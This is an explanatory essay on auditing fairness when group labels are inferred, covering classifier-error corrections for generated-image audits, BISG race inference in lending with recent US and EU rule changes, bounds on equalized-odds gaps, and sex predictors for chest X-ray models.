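Several earlier papers reported small improvements in fairness, here meaning equal shares. Choi and colleagues proposed importance weighting, which trains a generator to favour a small balanced dataset over a larger biased one, and reported a gain of 2.35% for gender. Two later methods, one by Teo and colleagues, reported further gains of 0.75% and 0.32%. All three figures are below 4.98%, the smallest error that Teo and colleagues found for the GANs with the usual method. They concluded that some of the reported progress might be unreliable.

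This comparison is too harsh, because a gain is a difference between two measured shares. If a classifier is equally accurate on the images from two generators, the 1 − α₁ in the formula cancels:

measured difference = true difference × (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

With ResNet-18, the multiplier is 0.93, so the measured difference is slightly smaller than the true difference but has the same sign. Classifier errors of this kind cannot make an improvement appear when there is none.

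Sampling error is a bigger problem for the smallest improvement, 0.32%, which is a change of about 0.14 percentage points in the share. Even with 12,000 images from each generator, the 95% margin of error for a difference in shares would be more than one percentage point.

A new training method might also make one group's faces harder to classify. If α₀ fell from 0.95 to 0.93 in the earlier example, the measured share of women would fall from 0.574 to 0.562 with no change in the true share. An error of this size could be mistaken for a small gain from the method, or could hide a real one.

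Teo and colleagues rechecked importance weighting by training generators with and without it. With weighting, the corrected share of the larger gender group fell from 0.738 to 0.690, and the two intervals were far apart, so the method seemed to help. The uncorrected share fell by almost the same amount, from 0.727 to 0.680. For hair colour, the correction mainly made the imbalance look more severe, raising the larger group's share from 0.729 to 0.803 for the generator trained without importance weighting. Each comparison used one generator of each kind, so the intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

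### When the accuracies do not carry over

CLEAM usually relies on classifier accuracies measured on real photographs, because the generated images have no labels. Teo and colleagues tested this substitution using their hand-labeled sets of generated images. For ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2 faces, the accuracies were 0.940 and 0.984, compared with 0.947 and 0.983 on real photographs. Using the accuracies from generated faces reduced CLEAM's average error for gender only from 0.90% to 0.68%. This was a favourable test, however, because the GANs were trained on photographs from the same celebrity collection used to measure the real-photograph accuracies.

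In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a harder test. They hand-labeled 6,000 images that three newer text-to-image generators produced from 100 neutral prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". CLIP labeled 97.5% of the men correctly but only 90.2% of the women. Teo and colleagues had assumed 99.8% for women, based on celebrity photographs.

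Correcting with the wrong accuracies can make the estimate worse. Women made up about 27.6% of the images in which Lyu and colleagues could identify a gender. Given its accuracy on those images, CLIP would classify 26.7% of them as women. Correcting this figure with the accuracies from celebrity photographs gives 24.9%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

The formula also assumes that every image shows one of the two groups. Lyu and colleagues could not identify a gender in 12.5% of the images, for example because they showed several people or no face. CLIP labels these images anyway. Some researchers discard images that CLIP classifies with low confidence, but one such rule also discarded 81% of the usable images and led to a 27% overestimate of one generator's bias. Lyu and colleagues had more success with a face detector and a second model that removes images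 of several people, which brought CLIP's bias scores within 1.3% of those from hand labels. They designed these filters after studying the errors on the same 6,000 images, so the filters may work less well on other images.

An easier way to measure a classifier's accuracy is to name the group in the prompt and treat it as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with prompts such as "a group of three Black women". On 1,832 faces, the classifier FairFace was right about gender more than 99% of the time, and another, DeepFace, 93% of the time. On Lyu and colleagues' hand-labeled images, FairFace recognized only 88% of the women. The two studies used different generators and different kinds of prompts. A prompt that asks for women probably produces more stereotypically feminine faces than a prompt that asks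 for a lawyer, and these are easier to classify. Accuracies measured with explicit prompts may therefore be too high for an audit that uses neutral ones.

Some recent audits still report uncorrected shares. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to classify 8,100 images, and it labeled 76.4% of them as men. One researcher checked 50 of the images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 86% to over 99%. The main finding, that most of the images showed men, holds despite this uncertainty, because DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of the women to turn an even split into 76.4%. But in 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, the measured share was too close to 50% to tell which gender was more common, even before allowing for classifier errors.

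In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue that fairness results for generators are rarely comparable between papers, and propose a standard card on which researchers list their prompts, metrics and other choices. If an audit relies on a classifier, the card should also give the classifier's accuracy on each group and the kind of images used to measure that accuracy.

### Extending the correction to equalized odds

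Equalized odds does not apply to group shares, but the same correction can help measure it when generated images are used to test another classifier. Suppose a company tests a smile detector on generated faces. It knows which faces are smiling (Y) and which ones the detector marks as smiling (Ŷ), but it has to use a gender classifier to infer each face's group.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 smiling faces, 6,000 are of women and 4,000 are of men. The detector finds 80% of the women's smiles and 60% of the men's, so the true TPR gap is 0.20. The gender classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 for women and 0.99 for men, so it labels 5,740 of the faces as women. Of the 7,200 smiling faces that the detector finds, the classifier labels 4,584 as women. The uncorrected TPRs are therefore 0.799 for women and 0.614 for men, a gap of 0.185.

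To correct the gap, apply the formula twice, once to all smiling faces and once to those that the detector found:

| | Labeled as women | Corrected share | Corrected number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 smiling faces | 5,740 | 0.600 | 6,000 |
| 7,200 detected smiles | 4,584 | 0.667 | 4,800 |

Women's TPR is then 4,800/6,000, or 0.80. Subtracting the women from each total leaves 2,400 detected smiles among 4,000 men, a TPR of 0.60.

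The FPR gap requires the same calculation on the unsmiling faces, with accuracies measured on unsmiling faces. A gender classifier might recognize women less reliably when they are not smiling. Suppose it correctly classifies only 80% of unsmiling women, and the detector's true FPRs are 0.30 for women and 0.10 for men, with the same numbers of each as before. Correcting with the 0.95 accuracy measured on smiling faces would give an FPR gap of 0.16 instead of the true 0.20.

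Even accuracies that are right for each outcome may not be enough, because the gender classifier's mistakes can also depend on the detector's decision. For example, both might make more mistakes on blurred faces. If the detector finds 70% of smiles for both genders, there is no TPR gap. But if the gender classifier recognizes 98% of the women whose smiles the detector finds and 88% of those whose smiles it misses, which averages 95%, the corrected figures show a TPR gap of nearly 0.06. Avoiding this error requires separate accuracies for detected and undetected smiles.

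Each additional split requires more hand-labeled images. In a related setting, for example, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an automatic scorer separately for two versions of a test. With 48 hand-labeled cases for each version, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to show which version scored higher. Without any hand-labeled cases, the error rates are unknown and the correction requires other assumptions.

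Hand labels also determine what the corrected gap measures, because the formula removes the effect of the classifier's disagreements with the annotators, but not of any mistakes or stereotypes the annotators share. This hardly matters for a generated face, which has no gender beyond its appearance. But a real person in a photograph may not belong to the group that annotators perceive, and only that person, or a record of what they have said, can settle which group they belong to.

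## Inferring race from names and addresses in lending data

An American lender that wants to check whether it treats racial groups equally in car lending usually has no record of its borrowers' self-reported race, but analysts can estimate race from names and addresses. These estimates can lead them to overstate or understate the gap between groups. For equalized odds, names and addresses generally cannot determine the TPR and FPR gaps, however many records the lender has.

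### Why lenders do not know applicants' race

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are home loans, some small-business loans, and voluntary questions that a lender asks to test its own compliance. Mortgage lenders must ask, but applicants may decline to answer. If they do, the CFPB tells the lender to note their race as best it can from appearance or surname.

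Lenders have no record of the borrower's race for most credit cards, car loans and student loans. Health insurers and hospitals may ask patients their race, but they lack this information for most of them. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute this gap to the cost of collecting the data and to patients' fear of discrimination. An online platform that asks users only for a name and an email address also lacks data on race.

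For decades, Regulation B barred lenders from asking about applicants' race but gave them a reason to estimate it. Under its "effects test", a lending practice could be illegal without any intent to discriminate if it hurt one group disproportionately and the lender could not justify it, a standard known as disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, explains that Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies in April 2025 to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement by spring 2026, and it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that removes the effects test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity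 Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the summary in its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The changes in that summary leave the ban on asking about race in place.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, include two firms that test lenders' models for bias and expect to lose business, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

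According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB says the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact. But the Fair Housing Act concerns housing, where lenders already record race. The federal effects test no longer applies to the loans for which an auditor has to infer race, so state law is now the main legal reason to infer it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules.

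European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as one of the "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only under narrow exceptions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems that need such data to detect and correct bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 extends it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new provision, Article 4a, as allowing this processing on an exceptional basis. The European Commission's proposal, available on IPEX, a database for EU parliaments, would have opened the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems, with safeguards. Europe's data protection authorities replied in January that simplifying the Act must not weaken the protection of personal data, Mondaq reports. Even with legal permission,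 a company that has never asked its customers about their ethnicity still has to ask them or infer it.

### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The best-known method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses two kinds of US census data. One gives the racial composition of the people with each surname, and the other gives the number of people of each race in each area. Bayes' rule combines them:

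P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last factor is the share of members of that race who live in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and members of group 2 are three times as likely as members of group 1 to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the two products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 1/3 for group 1 and 2/3 for group 2.

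The person can probably belong to group 2 even if most of the neighbourhood belongs to group 1. If group 1 makes up 80% of the country, the neighbourhood's residents are in the ratio 80 × 1 to 20 × 3, so 57% of them belong to group 1. The person still probably belongs to group 2, because the surname is also more common in that group, which accounts for 40% of the people with that name, twice its share of the country.

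BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. Marriage can break this assumption. A white woman who takes a Hispanic husband's surname may also be more likely than other white women to live in a largely Hispanic neighbourhood. BISG would then treat her name and address as independent evidence that she is Hispanic, although both follow from her marriage.

Loan applicants may also differ from the residents counted in the census. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 adults from each group, and 20 from group 1 and 10 from group 2 apply for a loan. Two thirds of the applicants belong to group 1, but an estimate based on the census would be one half. Everything below assumes that the group probabilities are right for the applicants, and collecting more records from the lender would not reveal an error.

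BISG became controversial after the CFPB used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which Ally settled for $98 million. Critics pointed out that the method had overstated racial gaps in tests on mortgage data, where borrowers' true race is recorded. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method overstated those gaps.

### Thresholded and weighted estimates

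An analyst can use these probabilities to estimate the gap in approval rates between groups in two ways. The first, the thresholded estimator, gives a person a proxy label, Â, for any group whose probability exceeds a cutoff q, such as 0.8. It leaves out everyone whose probabilities are all below the cutoff and compares approval rates between groups among the rest.

The weighted estimator leaves nobody out and assigns no labels. Someone with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 counts as a third of a member of group 1 and two thirds of a member of group 2. For each group u, the estimated approval rate is

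Σ P(A = u | Z) × Ŷ / Σ P(A = u | Z)

where Z stands for the proxy variables (here, surname and area), Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and the sums run over all applicants.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. Neighbourhood is the only available proxy for group, and the cutoff is 0.5. The first two rows of the table are their examples, with weighted estimates added. The last two rows use the same neighbourhoods with different approval rates. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's.

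| Approved in richer area, A / B | Approved in poorer area, A / B | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 80% / 60% | 80% / 60% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The thresholded estimator labels everyone in the richer area as group A and everyone in the poorer area as group B, so it measures the gap between the two areas. In the first row, the lender approves everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one. The 30 members of group B who got loans are counted as A, and the 30 members of group A who were denied are counted as B, so the estimated gap is 100 percentage points when the true gap is 40.

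The weighted estimator is exactly right in the first row because, within each area, approval does not depend on group. In general it credits both groups with the area's average approval rate. If members of group B do worse than their neighbours from group A, as in the third row, this raises B's estimated rate, lowers A's and understates the gap. If they do better than their neighbours, as in the second row, the gap comes out too large. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the estimator's only source of error when the group probabilities are correct:

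estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership in u and approval, given Z) / P(A = u)

In the third row, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in each area. Dividing by A's overall share of 0.5 gives 0.042, which is how far the estimate for group A falls below its true rate of 0.65. The estimate for group B is too high by the same amount.

The thresholded estimator has this problem and a second one. It is likely to label members of a group correctly only if they live where that group predominates, and their approval rates may differ from those of members who live elsewhere. With a high cutoff, this second error is usually the larger one because the estimator leaves out so many people.

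### The mortgage data

Chen and colleagues studied which errors dominate in practice using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had reported their own race. The public records contain no surnames, so the only proxy was the census tract, a small area with its own population figures. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, for example, 86% of adults were white and 10% were black, so every applicant from there received a 0.86 probability of being white and a 0.10 probability of being black.

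Chen and colleagues found that the thresholded estimator overstated the white-black and white-Hispanic gaps in approval rates. It got the white rate about right but put the black and Hispanic rates too low, because black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%, and made the overstatement worse. The weighted estimator understated both gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their black or Hispanic neighbours.

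Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a low cutoff. It looks better on these data because two errors happen to offset each other, and without the true labels an analyst cannot tell whether they will do so again. The thresholded estimator could err in either direction for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas.

Reporting both estimates does not always give a range that contains the true value, although it did for black and Hispanic applicants. In the toy examples, both estimates are too high in the second row of the table and too low in the fourth.

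All of these results concern approval rates, so the measure is demographic parity, not equalized odds.

### Why the TPR and FPR gaps are not identifiable

Kallus and colleagues extended the analysis to error rates. They assume an auditor has two datasets. The first contains each person's decision Ŷ, true outcome Y and proxy variables Z, but not their group. The second, such as a census, contains Z and the group A, but no decisions or outcomes. The auditor cannot link individuals across the two datasets.

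A quantity is identifiable if the available data fix its value. Here, the auditor knows how many people in each area repaid and were approved, and how many belong to each group, but not how these overlap. Take two areas with 100 people each:

| | Richer area (90 A, 10 B) | Poorer area (10 A, 90 B) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 60 | 30 |
| Rejected, would repay | 10 | 20 |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 10 |
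| Rejected, would default | 20 | 40 |

Guessing people's group from their area would be right 90% of the time. Yet the ten members of group B in the richer area could be the ten people the lender wrongly rejected, or they could all be among the 60 it rightly approved. Both possibilities fit the two datasets, but they imply very different true positive rates for group B. More data of the same kind would make the totals more precise but would not show how many members of group B the lender wrongly rejected.

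Kallus and colleagues prove that more than one value of the TPR gap normally fits the data, and likewise for the FPR gap (they use the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR). The only possible exceptions are when the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the combination of decision and outcome. Otherwise, any single estimate, including a weighted one, rests on an assumption that can't be tested with the two datasets.

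One such assumption is that decision and outcome, taken together, are independent of group given the proxies:

(Ŷ, Y) ⊥ A | Z

In lending, this means that among people with the same surname and address, group is unrelated to who gets a loan or who repays it. The auditor can then split the people in each cell of the table in proportion to the groups' shares of the area. In the richer area, 54 of the 60 approved repayers would belong to group A and 6 to group B. Kallus and colleagues think the assumption is unrealistic because a name and an address reveal so little about a person. The mortgage data support this view, at least for addresses, since white applicants and their black neighbours had different approval rates.

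An auditor who has the lender's model could satisfy one half of the assumption by including every input to the model in Z. Z would then determine the decision, so knowing the group would add no information about it. Chen and colleagues note that the weighted estimator of the approval gap is unbiased in this case. But the second dataset would have to contain the same inputs, and a census has no credit scores. Estimating equalized odds this way would also require repayment to be independent of group given those inputs, which knowing the model does not guarantee.

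### Computing the bounds

Without an assumption, the auditor can still calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. For two groups, the method of Kallus and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each value of Z, use the first dataset to estimate the shares of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and the second to estimate each group's share.
2. Find the limits on each overlap. If a group has share g and a combination has share c, their overlap is at least max(0, g + c − 1) and at most min(g, c). In the richer area, g is 0.90 for group A and c is 0.60 for approved repayers, so between 50 and 60 of the approved repayers belong to group A.
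3. Add up the overlaps over all values of Z. For the largest TPR gap, give group A as many approved repayers and as few rejected repayers as the limits allow, and give group B the rest.
4. Do the opposite for the smallest gap, and repeat both calculations with defaulters for the FPR gap.

In the example, the TPR gap is largest when all 70 of group A's repayers are approved. Group B then has 20 approved repayers and 30 rejected ones, so the TPR is 1.00 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The table gives the full results and the estimates that the independence assumption would produce.

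| Gap, A minus B | Smallest | Largest | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| TPR | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| FPR | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The data prove that the lender approves group A more often, but they do not show which group has the higher TPR or FPR. The intervals are wider for the error rates than for the approval rates because the error rates have uncertain denominators as well as uncertain numerators. The auditor knows how many people belong to each group, which is the denominator of the approval rate, but not how many of them would repay, which is the denominator of the TPR.

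Kallus and colleagues prove that these intervals are as narrow as possible, since every value inside them fits the data and no value outside does. In the example, however, the largest TPR gap and the largest FPR gap cannot occur together. The first requires the ten members of group B in the richer area to be rejected repayers, and the second requires them to be rejected defaulters. Looking at the two intervals separately therefore overstates the overall uncertainty about equalized odds.

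With more than two groups, the possible gaps form a region in several dimensions, which Kallus and colleagues trace by solving a series of optimization problems. An auditor can shrink this region by assuming that the relation between group and outcome changes only gradually with a numerical proxy such as income. The data alone cannot confirm this assumption, but it is weaker than assuming independence. The researchers also derive confidence intervals that extend the bounds at both ends to account for sampling error. Some other methods need only a predictor's error rates, and others combine the two datasets into synthetic records.

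### What the bounds reveal in practice

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on mortgages and on doses of a blood-thinning drug. The mortgage study used 14,903 applications from white, black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. It used county, income, or both as proxies for race. The records do not include repayment, so the study measures only the gap in approval rates.

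Each interval compared one group with the other two combined. All of them contained the true gap, which the researchers calculated from self-reported race, but they were wide and also contained zero. Income was the weakest proxy, and adding it to county barely narrowed the intervals. Assuming gradual change with income narrowed them somewhat. Under that assumption, the white approval rate had to be higher than the black rate or about the same, but it was still unclear whether white or Asian applicants had the higher rate. Sampling error contributed little to the width, so a larger sample would not have narrowed the intervals much. BISG would probably have given narrower intervals, because surnames add information and a county is a much coarser area than a census tract.

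A lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Without those outcomes, it could not calculate the TPR needed to measure equalized odds, even if it knew everyone's race. The first dataset in the method includes Y for everyone, so a real lending audit would need a further assumption about rejected applicants.

The drug study avoids this problem. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies greatly between patients. The data cover 4,891 white, black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues fitted a model that recommends either a high dose (over 35 mg a week), which counts as positive, or a low one. They split the patients evenly between the two datasets and used genetic variants, current medications, or both as proxies.

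Genetic variants alone were enough to show that the TPR was lower for Asian patients than for the others. With medications added, the interval for the difference in TPR between black patients and everyone else was entirely above zero at the 95% confidence level, so the model was better at recognizing black patients' need for a high dose. The direct comparison between black and white patients was inconclusive with every set of proxies. The study does not report the FPR gap, so it tests only equal opportunity.

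Bounds can therefore show which group has the higher TPR even when the data doesn't link race to decisions. But the genetic variants were unusually good proxies because they predict both the outcome and the group. They help determine how much warfarin a patient needs, and their frequencies differ between racial groups. Surnames and addresses are much weaker predictors of who will repay a loan.

### Objections to inferring race

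Inference assigns a race to people who were never asked, and sometimes to people who chose not to say. The US mortgage rule explicitly requires lenders to judge race by appearance or surname when an applicant declines to answer. People who withhold their race because they fear discrimination have reason to object, since a lender could misuse its stored guesses just as it could misuse their answers. Chen and colleagues note that regulators may use inferred race to assess disparities but that nobody may use it to make lending decisions. The weighted estimator and the bounds reduce the risk further, because neither requires labeling individuals. An auditor can work from totals for each surname and area and then discard them.

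BISG is most often wrong about people whose names and addresses are unusual for their group, such as a black applicant who lives in a mostly white suburb and has a surname common among white people. In the mortgage data, black applicants outside predominantly black tracts had higher approval rates than those inside them, so an audit that misses the applicants outside misjudges how the lender treats black applicants as a whole. BISG also works poorly for people whose parents belong to different groups if it has to place them in one.

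Defenders of inference reply that disparities would go unmeasured without it. They can point to evidence Rouzer cites for the second lawsuit that lenders still deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size. Researchers can establish this because mortgage lenders have to ask about race. For car loans and credit cards, researchers usually have no figure unless they estimate one, and without it they couldn't tell a lender with a large gap from a lender with none.

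This is a good reason to measure, but it supports asking people their race at least as much as guessing it. Regulation B already allows lenders to ask voluntary questions for self-tests. Even a modest number of answers would let a lender check BISG and see whether decisions depend on race among people with similar names and addresses, though people who answer may differ from those who don't. Where asking is impossible, the case for inferring race depends on how much it can reveal. If the interval for a TPR gap runs from a large advantage for one group to a large advantage for the other, auditors have guessed at people's race without learning which group the lender treats worse.

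## Bounding the gap with a sex predictor: chest X-rays

Surnames and addresses are weak evidence of race, which is one reason the bounds for lending data are so wide. A chest X-ray is much stronger evidence of sex. A neural network can identify a patient's sex from one about 98% of the time, which is useful because many medical image datasets don't include patient details. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) gives the example of a public competition to detect pneumonia. Dozens of radiologists annotated the X-rays, but the dataset left out age, sex and race, so nobody could use it to check whether the competing models worked equally well for men and women.

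An auditor with such images can run a sex predictor on them, use its predictions as proxy labels, and compare a disease classifier's error rates between the predicted sexes. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how many patients the sex predictor misclassifies and whether the disease classifier performs unusually well or badly on those patients.

### When the two models' mistakes are unrelated

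Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, analyze the easiest case. They assume that among people with the same true group and the same true outcome, the proxy label gives no information about the prediction:

Ŷ ⊥ Â | A, Y

Consider only the patients who are truly ill. Let q₁ be the share of those labeled group 1 who really belong to it, and q₀ the share of those labeled group 0 who really belong to that group. Under the assumption, mislabeled patients have the same TPR as the rest of their true group. Each measured rate is therefore a mixture of the two true rates:

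measured TPR₁ = q₁ × TPR₁ + (1 − q₁) × TPR₀

measured TPR₀ = (1 − q₀) × TPR₁ + q₀ × TPR₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true gap

If the true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.60 and both shares are 0.9, the measured TPRs are 0.78 and 0.62, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16. The smile detector's gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.185 for the same reason. The factor is never above 1, so the measured gap never exceeds the true gap. An auditor who knows q₁ and q₀ can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor. The same formula applies to the FPR gap, with shares calculated among healthy patients.

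When there are equal numbers of ill men and women, a proxy that makes a given number of mistakes shrinks the gap least if all of them fall on one sex, an odd result that Awasthi and colleagues prove. For example, the formula gives a factor of 0.80 for a predictor that mislabels 10% of each sex. A predictor that mislabels 20% of the women and none of the men makes the same number of mistakes, but its factor is 0.83.

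They tested the correction on 2,883 English and German footballers from the video game FIFA 20. One model predicted whether a player's wage was above the median from his age and skill rating, and another predicted his nationality from his name, with a 25% error rate. The assumption is plausible here because a name should give little information about age or skill once nationality and wage are known. The true TPR gap averaged 0.14, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 0.083 on average. When 100 players of known nationality were used to estimate the correction factor, the corrected estimate was off by 0.054, compared with 0.084 when the gap was calculated directly from those same players.

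The results were very different on the Adult income data, where the income classifier and the sex predictors used many of the same census answers. The true TPR gap between men and women was 0.115. Awasthi and colleagues tried seven sex predictors with accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%, and their estimates ranged from 0.103 to 0.205. Six of the seven overstated the gap, which the formula rules out, and the least accurate predictor came closest to the truth. Dividing by the factor increases an estimate that is already too large, so the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than the corrected one in their test.

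Awasthi and colleagues prove that the estimated gap can be 1, the maximum, when the true gap is 0, even with the most accurate group predictor the features allow. This can happen if the classifier and the group predictor rely on the same feature. The predicted group then matches the classifier's prediction, so everyone the classifier accepts is assigned to the same group.

Two networks that read the same X-ray may have a milder version of this problem, since a blurred image or an unusual body shape could mislead both. An auditor can test for it only with patients whose sex and diagnosis are both on record. If the auditor can look up some people's true group, Awasthi and colleagues suggest starting with the true positives the predictor is least certain about. On the Adult dataset, this took far fewer look-ups than choosing people at random.

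### Correcting a classifier with noisy groups

Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method uses group membership twice, first to choose the probabilities of changing a decision and then to apply them to each new person. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when the group labels are unreliable in the first step but correct in the second. For example, an employer might set up the correction using old records with guessed sexes, then ask each new applicant their sex.

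They prove that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can grow if two conditions hold. The first is the independence assumption above. The second is that, for each outcome, the shares of the two groups with wrong labels add up to at most 1, and neither share equals 1. This condition is lenient, since labels that are wrong for 40% of each group satisfy it.

The shrinkage formula shows that noise makes the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method still helps but corrects too little. In the earlier example, the true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.60 and the measured TPRs are 0.78 and 0.62. Suppose the method corrects only the TPR, by cancelling some positive decisions in the group with the higher rate. It keeps 0.62/0.78 of them, or 79%, which makes the measured rates equal. Applied to people's true groups, the same rule lowers 0.80 to 0.636, so a gap of 0.036 remains out of the original 0.20. A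 weaker correction also tends to reduce accuracy less. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it never reduces accuracy more than the full correction when all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and the labels are wrong equally often in each. In their other simulations, the exceptions were negligible as long as the original classifier was better than guessing in both groups.

They also ran the method on a survey of drug use with 1,885 respondents, guessing each person's sex from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness. The guesses were wrong 40% of the time, but the correction still reduced the TPR gap from 0.085 to 0.076 and the FPR gap from 0.106 to 0.065 for a classifier of amphetamine use. For cannabis use, the FPR gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073. The small sample is a likely cause, because that gap also rose when they used the respondents' true sex.

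Without independence, the correction can do harm. When Awasthi and colleagues flipped labels only for people the classifier had misclassified, the gap on the Adult data grew sharply even at moderate noise levels. They advise against post-processing for anyone who expects either condition to fail.

### The worst case without independence

Bharti and colleagues drop the independence assumption and ask how large the true gap could be. They need only two facts about the sex predictor:

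- U₀ = P(Â = 0, A = 1), the share of all patients who belong to group 1 but have the label 0;
- U₁ = P(Â = 1, A = 0), the share who belong to group 0 but have the label 1.

A second dataset with images and sexes but no diagnoses is enough to estimate both if it comes from the same population. This makes the method practical for images. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues also combine two datasets, but they require group probabilities for every value of the proxy variables, which is impractical for X-rays because no two are alike.

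Suppose an auditor has X-rays of 1,000 patients, 500 of them ill. Let group 1 be men and group 0 women. The sex predictor labels 250 of the ill patients as men and 250 as women. The disease classifier detects the illness in 200 of those labeled as men and 175 of those labeled as women. Among all 1,000 patients, the sex predictor mislabels 10 men as women (U₀ = 0.01) and 20 women as men (U₁ = 0.02).

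The auditor does not know who these 30 patients are, whether they are ill, or whether the disease classifier found them. To get the largest possible gap in men's favor, the auditor assumes that all 30 are ill, and that the classifier missed the 20 women labeled as men and found the 10 men labeled as women. Moving these patients to their true groups takes 20 missed patients away from the men and 10 found patients away from the women. To get the smallest gap, the auditor assumes instead that the classifier found the 20 women and missed the 10 men.

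| | Men's TPR | Women's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 200/250 = 0.80 | 175/250 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Largest gap | 210/240 = 0.875 | 165/260 = 0.635 | 0.24 |
| Smallest gap | 180/240 = 0.75 | 195/260 = 0.75 | 0 |

So if the sex predictor is right 97% of the time and the measured gap is 0.10, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.24. If the auditor could assume independence and an even split of the mistakes between ill and healthy patients, q₁ would be 0.96, q₀ would be 0.98, and the true gap would be 0.106. If the auditor could assume only the even split, the true gap would be between 0.05 and 0.17.

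In general, let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of all patients who are ill and labeled group 1 or group 0, let t₁ and t₀ be the measured TPRs, and let ΔU = U₀ − U₁. The argument above gives

largest gap = (r₁t₁ + U₀)/(r₁ + ΔU) − (r₀t₀ − U₀)/(r₀ − ΔU)

smallest gap = (r₁t₁ − U₁)/(r₁ + ΔU) − (r₀t₀ + U₁)/(r₀ − ΔU)

This is Theorem 1 in a slightly different form. It guarantees that the absolute value of the true gap is no larger than the larger of these two numbers' absolute values. The same formulas bound the FPR gap when r and t refer to healthy patients. Each bound is tight, meaning that some arrangement of the mistakes reaches it. But as with the lending bounds, the worst cases for the TPR and the FPR cannot both occur, since no mislabeled patient can be both ill and healthy.

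The theorem depends on a condition that Bharti and colleagues call Assumption 1. For each predicted group i and each outcome,

Uᵢ/rᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 − Uᵢ/rᵢ

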